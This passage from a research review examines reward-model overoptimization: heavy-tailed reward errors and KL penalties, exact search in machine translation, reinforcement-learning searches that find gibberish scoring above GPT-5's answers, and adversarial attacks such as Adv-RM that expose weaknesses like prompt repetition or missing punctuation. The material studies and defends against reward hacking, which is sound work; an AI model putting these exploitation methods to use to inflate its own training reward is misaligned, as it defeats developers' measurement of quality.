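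The search method could also be responsible. Scoring every token finds the exact maximum, but Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests only some substitutions and can get stuck, as the different results from the two starting points show. The true maximum for the longer question is at least 9.680, and a fluent sentence might reach it. Christian and colleagues show that garbled text can score high, but they do not report the score of a well-written answer to the same question, so it is unclear whether garbled text scores higher than good text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues, who searched by reinforcement learning, made that comparison.

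The search never adds or removes tokens, so it also cannot show whether longer answers score higher. The best string of about 20 tokens scored only 0.2 points more than the best short one, but the strings answered different questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A high-scoring string is a danger in training only if its score is high enough to offset its improbability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can prevent a policy from exploiting such strings. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error.

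Their answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a value exceeds x. The distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

e^(s·x) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

This means F̄ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Otherwise the distribution is *light-tailed*. A bell curve is light-tailed, while a distribution with F̄(x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

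Theorem 1 says that a heavy-tailed distribution can be changed to have as high an average as one likes while staying as close to the original, in KL divergence, as one likes. The proof moves a small amount of probability, c/t, onto values above a threshold t. This raises the average by about c or more, since each of those values is at least t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / F̄(t) ).

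The table shows the divergence for c = 10, including a small term that this formula leaves out.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | Divergence if F̄(t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if F̄(t) = e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

As the threshold rises, the same gain in average score requires fewer and fewer nats with the heavy tail, but still about 10 nats with the exponential tail.

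For language models, the theorem describes a policy that almost always writes what the starting model would but occasionally produces a string with an enormous score. If true utility is light-tailed, the average utility of such policies approaches the starting model's as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. A reader commenting on an earlier post about the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that the extreme outputs would have to appear during training, where their scores would make them easy to notice. The post was revised in response to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible".

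Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL coefficient β approaches zero. (The theorem also requires the scores to have a continuous distribution.)

This result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues do not expect that to hold in practice. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2 for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on other answers. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling answer as from one whose quality is above 6. Strong selection for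 high scores therefore returns middling answers.

This could explain why the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell even though reward-model scores appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider it the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. They also simulated best-of-n with utility and error drawn independently from standard distributions. With bell-curve errors, the true utility of the selected sample kept rising as n grew. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then began to fall at around a few hundred samples. This supports Gao and colleagues' caveat that noise alone could cause such a fall.

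In a separate demonstration, the researchers added a heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to a reward model's score. They trained a small language model on the modified score, with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. The policy first used "the" somewhat more than usual and later filled its answers with it, while the reward passed a billion. This shows that the mechanism can occur in training, but the researchers had built the flaw into the reward.

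### Scores on a finite set of strings

A length limit leaves only finitely many strings, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote that such scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Above the maximum, F̄(x) is zero, so e^(s·x) · F̄(x) is also zero and cannot grow to infinity. Theorem 1's conclusion that the average can grow without limit therefore fails. Theorem 4 doesn't strictly apply either, because it assumes that utility has no upper limit.

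Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range. In the table's heavy-tailed example, a policy could still gain more than 10 points on average at a divergence of about 0.02 nats if scores were capped at 20,000, but not if they were capped at 20. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how high the scores go and how improbable the highest-scoring strings are.

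### Random strings and a search on Starling 7B

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with each of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project. They also had Meta's Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 strings of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

The smaller model's scores for random strings roughly followed a bell curve, and so did Starling's scores for the strings that Llama wrote. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier and more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. The strings from Llama matter more for the theorem, which is about the distribution of scores under the starting model. But a sample of 16,000 is too small to provide much evidence about strings with a probability of one in a billion.

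The researchers therefore searched for high-scoring strings on Starling with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster variant of the method that Christian and colleagues used. The best string scored 2.2377. Its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70 over 133 tokens, or about −10 per token. Choosing uniformly among Llama's 32,000 tokens would give each one a log-probability of about −10.4, so the string was almost as improbable as random text.

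Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. They give its gain in average score as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571. That expression equals 0.01905, and getting 0.02571 requires adding the two numbers, so Llama's average score was probably −0.3329 and the formula is missing a minus sign. The divergence formula seems to contain a similar error. As printed, 0.01 × (log 0.01 − 1339.70) equals −13.44, but with a plus sign it equals 13.35 nats, the value they report.

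With either sign, the gain is tiny for so large a divergence. Best-of-n with about 1.7 million samples would have the same divergence, and if ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring sample would be about 5 standard deviations above the average. Even a weak KL penalty outweighs the gain from the string. With β at 0.002, always writing it would add 2.57 points of reward but incur a penalty of 2.68.

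This result does not rule out other harmful strings. The search maximized the score without regard to probability, but a policy under a KL penalty benefits most from a string that scores fairly well and is not too improbable. The short headings that Zhao and colleagues' grader wrongly rewarded were strings of this kind. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the possible strings and that a stronger method might find higher-scoring ones.

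### Exact search in machine translation

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) shows how different a true maximum can be from the result of an ordinary search. For each of 2,169 English sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search over whole sentences to find the most probable German translation under a trained translation model. They maximized the model's own probability, not a learned reward, so the results are not degenerate outputs in the sense used for reward models.

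They could do so because the probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are all below 1, so each added token lowers it. The method first uses beam search to find a good complete translation. It then explores other translations token by token and abandons each partial one as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This pruning never discards the most probable translation, because adding more tokens to an abandoned one could not raise its probability.

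The table compares three methods. Greedy search always takes the most probable next token, and the beam search here keeps ten partial translations at each step.

| Search method | BLEU | Maximum missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The approximate methods gave usable translations because they failed to find the empty one. Even beam search with a beam size of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows translation quality, measured by BLEU, peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as translations become too short.

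Length matters because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. The empty translation is more probable if the model gives a higher probability than that to stopping immediately. For 40 tokens, that threshold falls to about one in a trillion. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. For three other translation models, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

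This optimum is at the shortest possible length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring ones were still between 0.3 and 0.5 times its length. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU and beam search 37.0 on the 48.3% of sentences for which exact search finished in time. So the most probable translation of the right length was a good one, and the translation model's main error was in length. Christian and colleagues also fixed the length in their search, but their reward model still gave high scores to garbled text, so its errors also involved the choice and order of words.

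Dividing the log-probability by the length, as BARTScore does, removed the preference for short translations. Exact search scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But Stahlberg and Byrne limited the translations' length, for example to 1.2 times that of the source sentence, so they could not tell whether a long repetitive loop would have had a higher normalized log-probability.

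Their pruning method does not work for a reward model that scores whole responses. An extra token can raise the score as well as lower it, so the search cannot safely abandon a poor beginning that may still lead to the highest-scoring answer. The exact maximum of a reward model is therefore known only for very short answers. For longer ones, each search gives a lower bound on the maximum, but the text it finds may look nothing like the highest-scoring text.

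## Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that a reward model scores above GPT-5's answers, and found it for almost every prompt they tested. These results are from *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, the first version of the paper now called *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1. It belongs to a series whose developers assembled 26 million curated comparisons, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes. The model ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on its predecessor. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that most of the test's 1,865 cases consist of a prompt, one good response and three worse ones, with all the responses written by language models. A reward model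 can therefore rank first and still give absurd scores to text that no language model would normally write.

### Training through a scrambled vocabulary

Every language model numbers the tokens in its vocabulary, and the same number can stand for different tokens in different models. Normally a program turns the policy's tokens into text, then splits the text into the reward model's tokens. Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with a fixed relabelling. In their same-number setting, they changed each token of Qwen3-8B's response to the token with the same number in Llama's vocabulary. In their shuffled setting, they reassigned every token using a random reordering of the vocabulary, fixed before training.

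Either way, a fluent answer turns into nonsense before the reward model scores it. The shuffle works like a simple cipher that always replaces a common word with the same odd fragment, so the text keeps its patterns of repetition but loses its meaning.

The policy trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. In each of ten passes, it generated eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens to every prompt, or about 800,000 responses in all. The reward model gave it only a score for each response. For the test, the policy generated eight responses to each of 100 other prompts, which asked for facts, opinions, creative writing or random choices. Zhang and colleagues compared each response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They also scored random token strings as a control and repeated the experiment with a second reward model, which was built on Qwen3 and ranked sixth on the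 same benchmark.

| Responses | Llama-based model: average score | Above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random token strings | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained, same-number | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

These averages cover the same 100 prompts, so they can be compared within each reward model. In the shuffled setting, the Llama-based model scored the nonsense an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Kwa and colleagues' search on Starling 7B found a string that scored only about 2.6 points above the starting model's average.

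### Code fragments, foreign words and a reserved token

One test prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The same-number policy's response mixes apostrophes, scraps of several languages and many repetitions of the Czech word for "everything". Between them, a reserved token (a placeholder with no meaning) appears repeatedly. The relabelling probably contributed to this repetition, because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's and every token numbered beyond the end of Llama's list became the last token on that list.

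Another prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The shuffled policy's response repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among foreign words and punctuation. The response optimized against the Qwen-based model for the same prompt repeats "LoginPage" and the German word for "now".

The nonsense graduate-school response scored 36.50 and GPT-5's answer scored 28.75. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead gives odds of about 2,300 to 1 that a person would prefer the nonsense. For the story, the scores were 43.75 and 30.63, which gives odds of about 500,000 to 1. The leads in the printed examples for the Qwen-based model are much smaller, at 2.25 and 1.18 points, which gives odds of about 9 to 1 and 3 to 1.

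The scores of the trained nonsense varied little between responses to the same prompt. In the same-number setting, the lowest of eight responses averaged 32.16 on the Llama-based model and the highest 35.01. In the shuffled setting on the Qwen-based model, 57 of the 800 responses scored no higher than GPT-5's answer, and 48 of these came from six prompts on which every response failed. The nonsense probably scores about the same whatever the prompt and loses only where GPT-5's answer scores unusually high. If so, these strings resemble the hotel sentence that BLEURT scored high against unrelated references.

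### Random strings score low

Random tokens scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model and 16 points below on the Qwen-based one, which suggests that the scores don't simply rise with distance from ordinary text.

The shuffled run on the Llama-based model is further evidence that a text's distance from the human comparison data alone predicts very little about its score. Before training, the policy's scrambled answers averaged −18.15, almost 15 points lower than the random strings. By the end of training, the same policy's output, shuffled the same way, averaged +43.78. All three kinds of text are very far from anything people compared, yet their average scores span 62 points, because the score depends on the particular tokens and their arrangement.

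The low scores of the random strings rule out only the crudest form of the extrapolation argument, which is that unfamiliar text should generally score high. The theorems about rays allow the final slope to be negative in most directions and positive in a few. A random string is like a step in an arbitrary direction, whereas reinforcement learning could have found one of the rare directions in which the score climbs. The random strings also had similar scores, which fits the finding of Kang and colleagues that predictions for unfamiliar inputs tend towards a constant.

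The random strings' scores also vary so little that successful strings must be very rare, and random sampling would practically never find one. On the Llama-based model, the lowest-scoring of eight random strings per prompt averaged −4.16 and the highest-scoring −2.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. This puts GPT-5's average about 33 standard deviations above the random strings' average, and the shuffled policy's about 73 above it.

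The counting argument still allows such scores. If each of the 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ possible strings of 2,048 tokens had an independent score drawn from a bell curve, the highest would be about 219 standard deviations above the average. Real scores are not independent, and nobody knows whether a bell curve describes them that far from the average, so this is only a rough check that there are enough strings for such scores to occur.

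Training found strings that sampling could not because it can build on small gains. Before training began, nine of the 800 scrambled answers scored above GPT-5's answer, although no random string did. Those nine must have scored higher than every random string for the same prompts, so the scrambled answers varied widely around their low average. The algorithm compares eight responses to a prompt and needs only differences between their scores, so a policy that starts at −18 can learn as well as one that starts at +18. Each small gain then gives the next set of responses a better starting point.

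### A jump in the last 256 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the high score builds up with length. They took the finished responses from the same-number setting on the Llama-based model, cut them at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. The shortest versions had negative average scores. As length increased, the averages fluctuated at modest positive values, reaching about 7 at 1,792 tokens, below GPT-5's 17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average was above 30.

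If the score had kept rising at the average rate that took it from 0 to 7 over the first 1,792 tokens, it would have reached 8 at 2,048. Instead, it rose at least 23 points over the last eighth of the response, more than 20 times as fast. A piecewise-linear function can bend near the end, but the extrapolation argument depends on the score settling into a steady trend outside the data, as happened almost immediately in the networks of Xu and colleagues. A length of 2,048 tokens is also not extraordinary for a chat answer. These responses are unfamiliar because of their content, which was just as strange at 1,792 tokens.

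Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extreme reward emerges only when a long enough portion of the pattern is present. The figures also fit an explanation in which length hardly matters. The reward model scored only complete responses during training, so training did not reward the policy for making the first 1,792 tokens score well on their own. The tokens that cause the extreme reward may be near the end, where reward models of this type usually compute the score. Because the cuts are 256 tokens apart, the jump could even come from a single token.

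Cutting a response short also may not show what a shorter response could score. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The low scores at 1,024 tokens are for the first half of a longer string. A policy trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens might produce a different string of that length that scores above 30.

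Scoring the last 256 tokens alone would help separate the explanations, as would removing 256 tokens from the middle and keeping the ending. Cutting the middle should lower the score about as much as cutting the end if the pattern needs a certain length, and less if the ending is responsible.

The highest score is at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, as it would be for a corner solution, but the policy had also learned to score well at that length because it was the limit in training. The test covers one relabelling and one reward model, and it has no responses beyond the limit. To show that the reward itself favours greater length, researchers would have to train separate policies with limits of, say, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The best score should rise with each limit if the extrapolation argument is right, but it could be about the same at all three if the policies merely fit their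 strings to the length available.

### Searching from readable text

A search that starts from readable text finds different flaws. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, let the policy's text reach the reward model unchanged but altered the objective. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. One, R₁, is the target, and the other, R₂, serves as a rough check on quality. The policy starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and receives

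R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)

whenever R₁ scores the response above the starting model's average for that prompt. Otherwise it receives R₁ minus a constant large enough to make the reward lower than any in the first case. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ at 10, a fall of one standard deviation on the second model is worth as much as a rise of ten on the target.

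Adv-RM therefore seeks responses that the second model scores very low but the target scores above average, even if far below the target's maximum. This is a weaker test than outscoring GPT-5's answers, but it shows how bad a response can be and still score above average.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people judge 50 response pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored one response higher but the judges considered it worse. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy against the target alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

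| Target | Weakness that Adv-RM found | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

When language models repeated the judging, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that such judges may overrate the same responses as the targets.

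The weaknesses have little in common, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all from one reward model to another. This suggests that the flaws are separate and accidental, as the counting argument predicts. But the method partly guarantees this result. For two of the three targets, the second reward model was the 70-billion-parameter one, so the search had already discarded responses that this model scored highly. Adv-RM cannot find a flaw that both models share, as its developers acknowledge.

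In a simulated version of the experiment, where a gold reward model replaced human judgement, ordinary overoptimization of the kind that can occur in real training often produced good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Only 1.3% of its attacks met a strict criterion, which required the target reward model to score the response above average and the gold model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below. Adv-RM met this criterion on all 128 test prompts, but only 16% of the time with the two reward models weighted equally. The fluent policy therefore produced very bad text mainly because its objective heavily rewarded bad text.

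### Retraining on the examples

Adv-RM's examples are also useful as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary answers and labelled the ordinary answers as better. They added these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked.

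Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with standard training. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Using more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. Two rounds also tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

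A failed attack shows only that one kind of search no longer finds flaws, so the repaired model may still be vulnerable to other kinds. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues did not test this, and they tested it with their own methods. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B with several kinds of altered text, including typos, gradient-guided token swaps and inserted sentences. Then they edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying to make each one score higher than the preferred answer. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attempts as 512.

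| Type of edit | Standard reward model | After combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, repeated and swapped words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible substitute words | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The retraining helped modestly, making attacks slower and less reliable, but most still succeeded. Protection also transferred unevenly, as the substitute words show. In reinforcement learning, policies trained against the more robust reward models stayed closer to the starting model. A language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter robust model to those from a policy trained against a standard reward model, by 46.3% to 42.6% with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and by 46.1% to 39.9% with 0.02. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding their own strings to a reward model's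 training data.

### The route from ordinary text to gibberish

The relabelling is artificial, because in normal training the reward model receives the text that the policy wrote. The policy also normally starts with fluent answers that already score fairly well. Zhang and colleagues' policy started with nonsense that averaged −18.15, so it had no good answers to move away from. The strings it found prove that maxima of this kind exist, but an ordinary policy would have to reach them through mixtures of good text and nonsense that score worse than what it already writes. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that such mixtures usually do score worse. When they inserted a random, unrelated sentence into a good answer, the standard reward model's score rose in only 2.33% of cases.

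The experiment also doesn't show that the best possible response is gibberish. The shuffle can be reversed exactly, so some output of the policy would become a perfect story about a girl and her dog after relabelling. The policy had practically no chance of writing that output, and instead improved on the nonsense it was already writing. A fluent answer might also score above 43.75, though GPT-5's did not.

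A KL penalty adds a second obstacle. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a gibberish string a log-probability of −10, about the figure for Kwa and colleagues' string. A policy that always writes 2,048 such tokens has a divergence of 20,480 nats, so a lead of 26.3 points outweighs the penalty only if β is below 26.3/20,480, or about 0.0013. The real threshold is probably higher, because repeated fragments become easier to predict as they recur. If the average were −2 per token, the threshold would be 0.0064. In either case, the penalty would outweigh the lead at the β of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used when their policy collapsed to a heading, but not at the 0.001 in the repetition experiments of Zhang, Shan and colleagues. Some developers use no penalty.

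With a penalty that weak, the main protection is that the policy almost never produces these strings. Researchers could test how effective this protection is by planting the strings in a policy's fine-tuning data at low rates, as Lyu and colleagues did with empty answers, and then training the policy normally without the relabelling.

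## What changes when the input is a finite sequence of tokens

The argument about rays depends on moving an input outwards without limit, which is impossible with text. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward model first looks up each token in a table of fixed vectors, one per token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each position in a response has 128,000 possible vectors, and no text can produce a vector between or beyond them.

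There are about 10^10460 possible responses of 2,048 tokens. Because this number is finite, some response always scores highest, however the network behaves on inputs that no text can produce. Several responses may share the top score. If the score is a 16-bit number, for example, it can take at most 65,536 values, far fewer than there are responses.

An optimizer can still increase the length of the response, the number of times a token appears in it, and the size of a rare combination of tokens, but the length limit caps all three. A reward can extend a trend beyond its training data only along a feature that tokens can change.

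### Most strings are long and unreadable

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 128,000, so only about one string in 128,000 is shorter than the limit. Even if length had no effect on the score, the highest-scoring string would almost certainly be as long as the limit allows, so an optimum at the limit is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it appears.

Readable strings are far rarer. Suppose 100 tokens could plausibly come next at each point in a readable response. There are then 100^2048, or 10^4096, readable strings of full length, which is one in every 10^6364 possible strings of that length.

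If N independent scores follow a bell curve, the highest is about √(2 · ln N) standard deviations above the average. That is 137 standard deviations for the readable strings and 219 for the unreadable ones. Both figures grow with the square root of the length, so their ratio is the same at any length. At these lengths a moderate difference between the two averages hardly matters, and the highest-scoring string is readable only if the standard deviation of the unreadable strings' scores is less than 63% of that of the readable strings' scores.

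Real scores are not independent, so the calculation shows only that accidental high scores are possible, not that a trained reward model assigns them.

### Free vectors compared with real tokens

The theorems about rays concern inputs that can take any value. To find out how much of the behaviour they describe can occur with text, researchers could optimize one reward model over three sets of inputs: the vectors of real tokens, weighted averages of those vectors, and vectors with any entries. Each set contains the one before it, so the true maximum cannot fall from one to the next.

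In a toy model where the score is a linear function of the vector at one position, a weighted average of token vectors can't score higher than the best token, because its score is the weighted average of the tokens' scores. An unconstrained vector, however, can raise the score without limit. In a real reward model, the final normalization rules out infinite scores, but the maximum over unconstrained vectors may still be well above the score of the best text.

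No study found so far makes this comparison on one reward model under matched conditions. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Reward Under Attack*. They added extra input to eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, to raise their scores under a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding a single free vector at the end of each solution raised the average score "substantially", but they show this only in a plot. Adding one real token raised the average from 0.237 to 0.289, while 50 tokens raised it to 0.576 and 100 tokens to 0.954, out of a maximum of 1. One free vector seems to raise the score as much as many real tokens do, but without a figure for the vector, the size of the gap is unknown. The search over real tokens also had an extra term in its objective, to push each position towards a single token.

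Tejaswi and colleagues used gradients from a reward model to steer a diffusion language model, which starts from a blank response and fills in many positions in parallel. They compared gradients computed from averaged vectors with gradients computed from sampled tokens. On prompts from RewardBench 2, the best of four responses scored 2.19 with averaged vectors and 2.95 with sampled tokens when the sampling temperature was low. At a higher temperature, averaged vectors did better, scoring 3.95 against 3.62. The reward model scored the finished text in every case, so these figures measure how well each kind of gradient guides a search, not how high the score can go on averaged inputs.

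Older work on single neurons suggests that input vectors end up far from any text when they are optimized without being restricted to real words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, looked for inputs that strongly activate neurons in a network trained on image captions. The unrestricted vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction. Replacing each vector with that word produced inputs that activated the neurons less than ordinary phrases from the captions did. A method that gradually forced each position towards one word produced stronger activations than the ordinary phrases. For one neuron, the best phrase from the captions, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", reached an activation of 48.44, and a list of five words that included "fangs", "calzone" and "raspberries"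 reached 64.46.

The same kind of method has worked less well on larger networks. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) reports that the method failed on BERT, an early language model from Google, and searches over real tokens instead. A reward may therefore rise steeply between and beyond the token vectors without affecting the text an optimizer finds.

### When the best string is a repetition

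Repetition can follow from the way a reward adds up. As a toy example, let each token v be worth a fixed amount s(v) wherever it appears, so that a response of n tokens scores

r(y) = s(y₁) + s(y₂) + … + s(yₙ).

Replacing any other token with the most valuable one raises the score, so the best response of n tokens is the most valuable token repeated n times. If that token's value is positive, each extra copy raises the score, so the best response fills the length limit. If every token has a negative value, the best response is empty and scores 0.

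As with summed step scores, subtracting a constant from every value can switch the output from one extreme of length to the other. No uniform bonus or penalty per token produces a sensible length in between.

The ellipses that spread through the translations from Pang and colleagues' policy are close to the first case, because each one added almost a full point. Log-probability is closer to the second, because a token's log-probability is never positive. This is why Stahlberg and Byrne found so many empty translations at the maximum. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) reports that developers had to guess the value of a length bonus, and that their guesses strongly affected the rankings in translation competitions.

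If each extra copy of a token adds less to the score than the one before, the best response mixes several tokens. Suppose that n copies of one token add 2√n to the score and m copies of another add √m. With 2,048 positions, the best split is four to one, or about 1,638 copies of the first and 410 of the second. This mixture scores about 101, while filling every position with the first token scores about 91. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found repeats a handful of fragments, so it looks more like this mixture than like a single repeated token.

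Order matters in real text, so a second toy example gives a value to each pair of neighbouring tokens. With three tokens, let the values be:

- A followed by B: 3
- B followed by A: 1
- A followed by A: 1.5
- C followed by C: 1.8
- every other pair: 0

Over ten transitions, ABAB… scores 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20, CCC… scores 18 and AAA… scores 15. The alternating string scores highest of the three because going from A to B and back averages 2 per transition, even though the transition from B to A scores only 1. The optimum is slightly irregular, since doubling one A, as in AABAB…, raises the score to 1.5 + 5 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 20.5. Such irregularities add at most a constant to the score, while the loop's contribution grows with length.

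The general proof cuts a long response into loops. Whenever a token appears twice, the stretch from its first appearance to its second is a loop, and removing it leaves a shorter valid response. After enough cuts no token appears twice, so the remainder has fewer transitions than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Each removed loop has an average score per transition no higher than the best loop's. A very long response can therefore exceed the best loop's average only slightly, and a response that repeats the best loop reaches it.

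Even a reward that adds up scores over pairs of tokens need not produce visible repetition in responses of realistic length. The highest-scoring loop could pass through as many as 128,000 different tokens, so a 2,048-token response would end before anything recurred. Repetition becomes visible only if a short loop has the highest or nearly the highest average score. A transformer can also compare each token with all earlier ones and lower the score when text recurs, which neither toy reward can do. Repetition therefore results when a reward adds up local scores without reducing them for repeated text.

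An optimizer may also get stuck in a lower-scoring loop. Moving from C to any other token scores 0, while repeating C scores 1.8, so a search that compares only the next transition keeps repeating C and never reaches the higher-scoring loop between A and B.

### One string per prompt

Training adjusts the probabilities of responses, and its objective is linear in those probabilities. If the policy gives response y to prompt x the probability π(y|x), the expected reward is

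E[r] = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y).

For each prompt, a policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the trained reward model's fixed scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. Without a penalty, some optimal policy therefore gives all its probability to a single response for each prompt. If several responses tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good.

This holds for every reward, even if the network that computes it is highly nonlinear, and would hold even if perfect judges gave the scores. So when a policy collapses onto one output per prompt, that isn't evidence that the reward model extrapolates linearly or that the output is bad. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts.

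*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the result a geometric form that also covers decisions made one step at a time. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, as Kwa and colleagues also define them. The possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, so at least one corner maximizes it.

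A policy at a corner of the polytope always produces the same response to a given prompt, but the text of that response need not be extreme and may be short and sensible.

The geometry also offers an explanation of overoptimization. Take a toy example with a single prompt and three possible responses.

| Response | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 2 | 2 |
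| Flawed | 3 | 0.5 |

The policies form a triangle with one response at each corner. The starting policy is at the center, where each response has a probability of one third and true quality averages 0.83. The direction in which the learned reward rises fastest moves probability from the useless response mostly to the flawed one, and a little to the good one. When the useless response's probability reaches zero, the good one has 40% and the flawed one 60%, and true quality has risen to 1.10. The policy is now on an edge of the triangle, where it can raise the learned reward only by moving probability from the good response to the flawed one. True quality then falls, reaching 0.50 when the flawed response has all the probability, which is lower than at the start. The learned reward rises throughout, from 1.67 to 2.6 and then 3.

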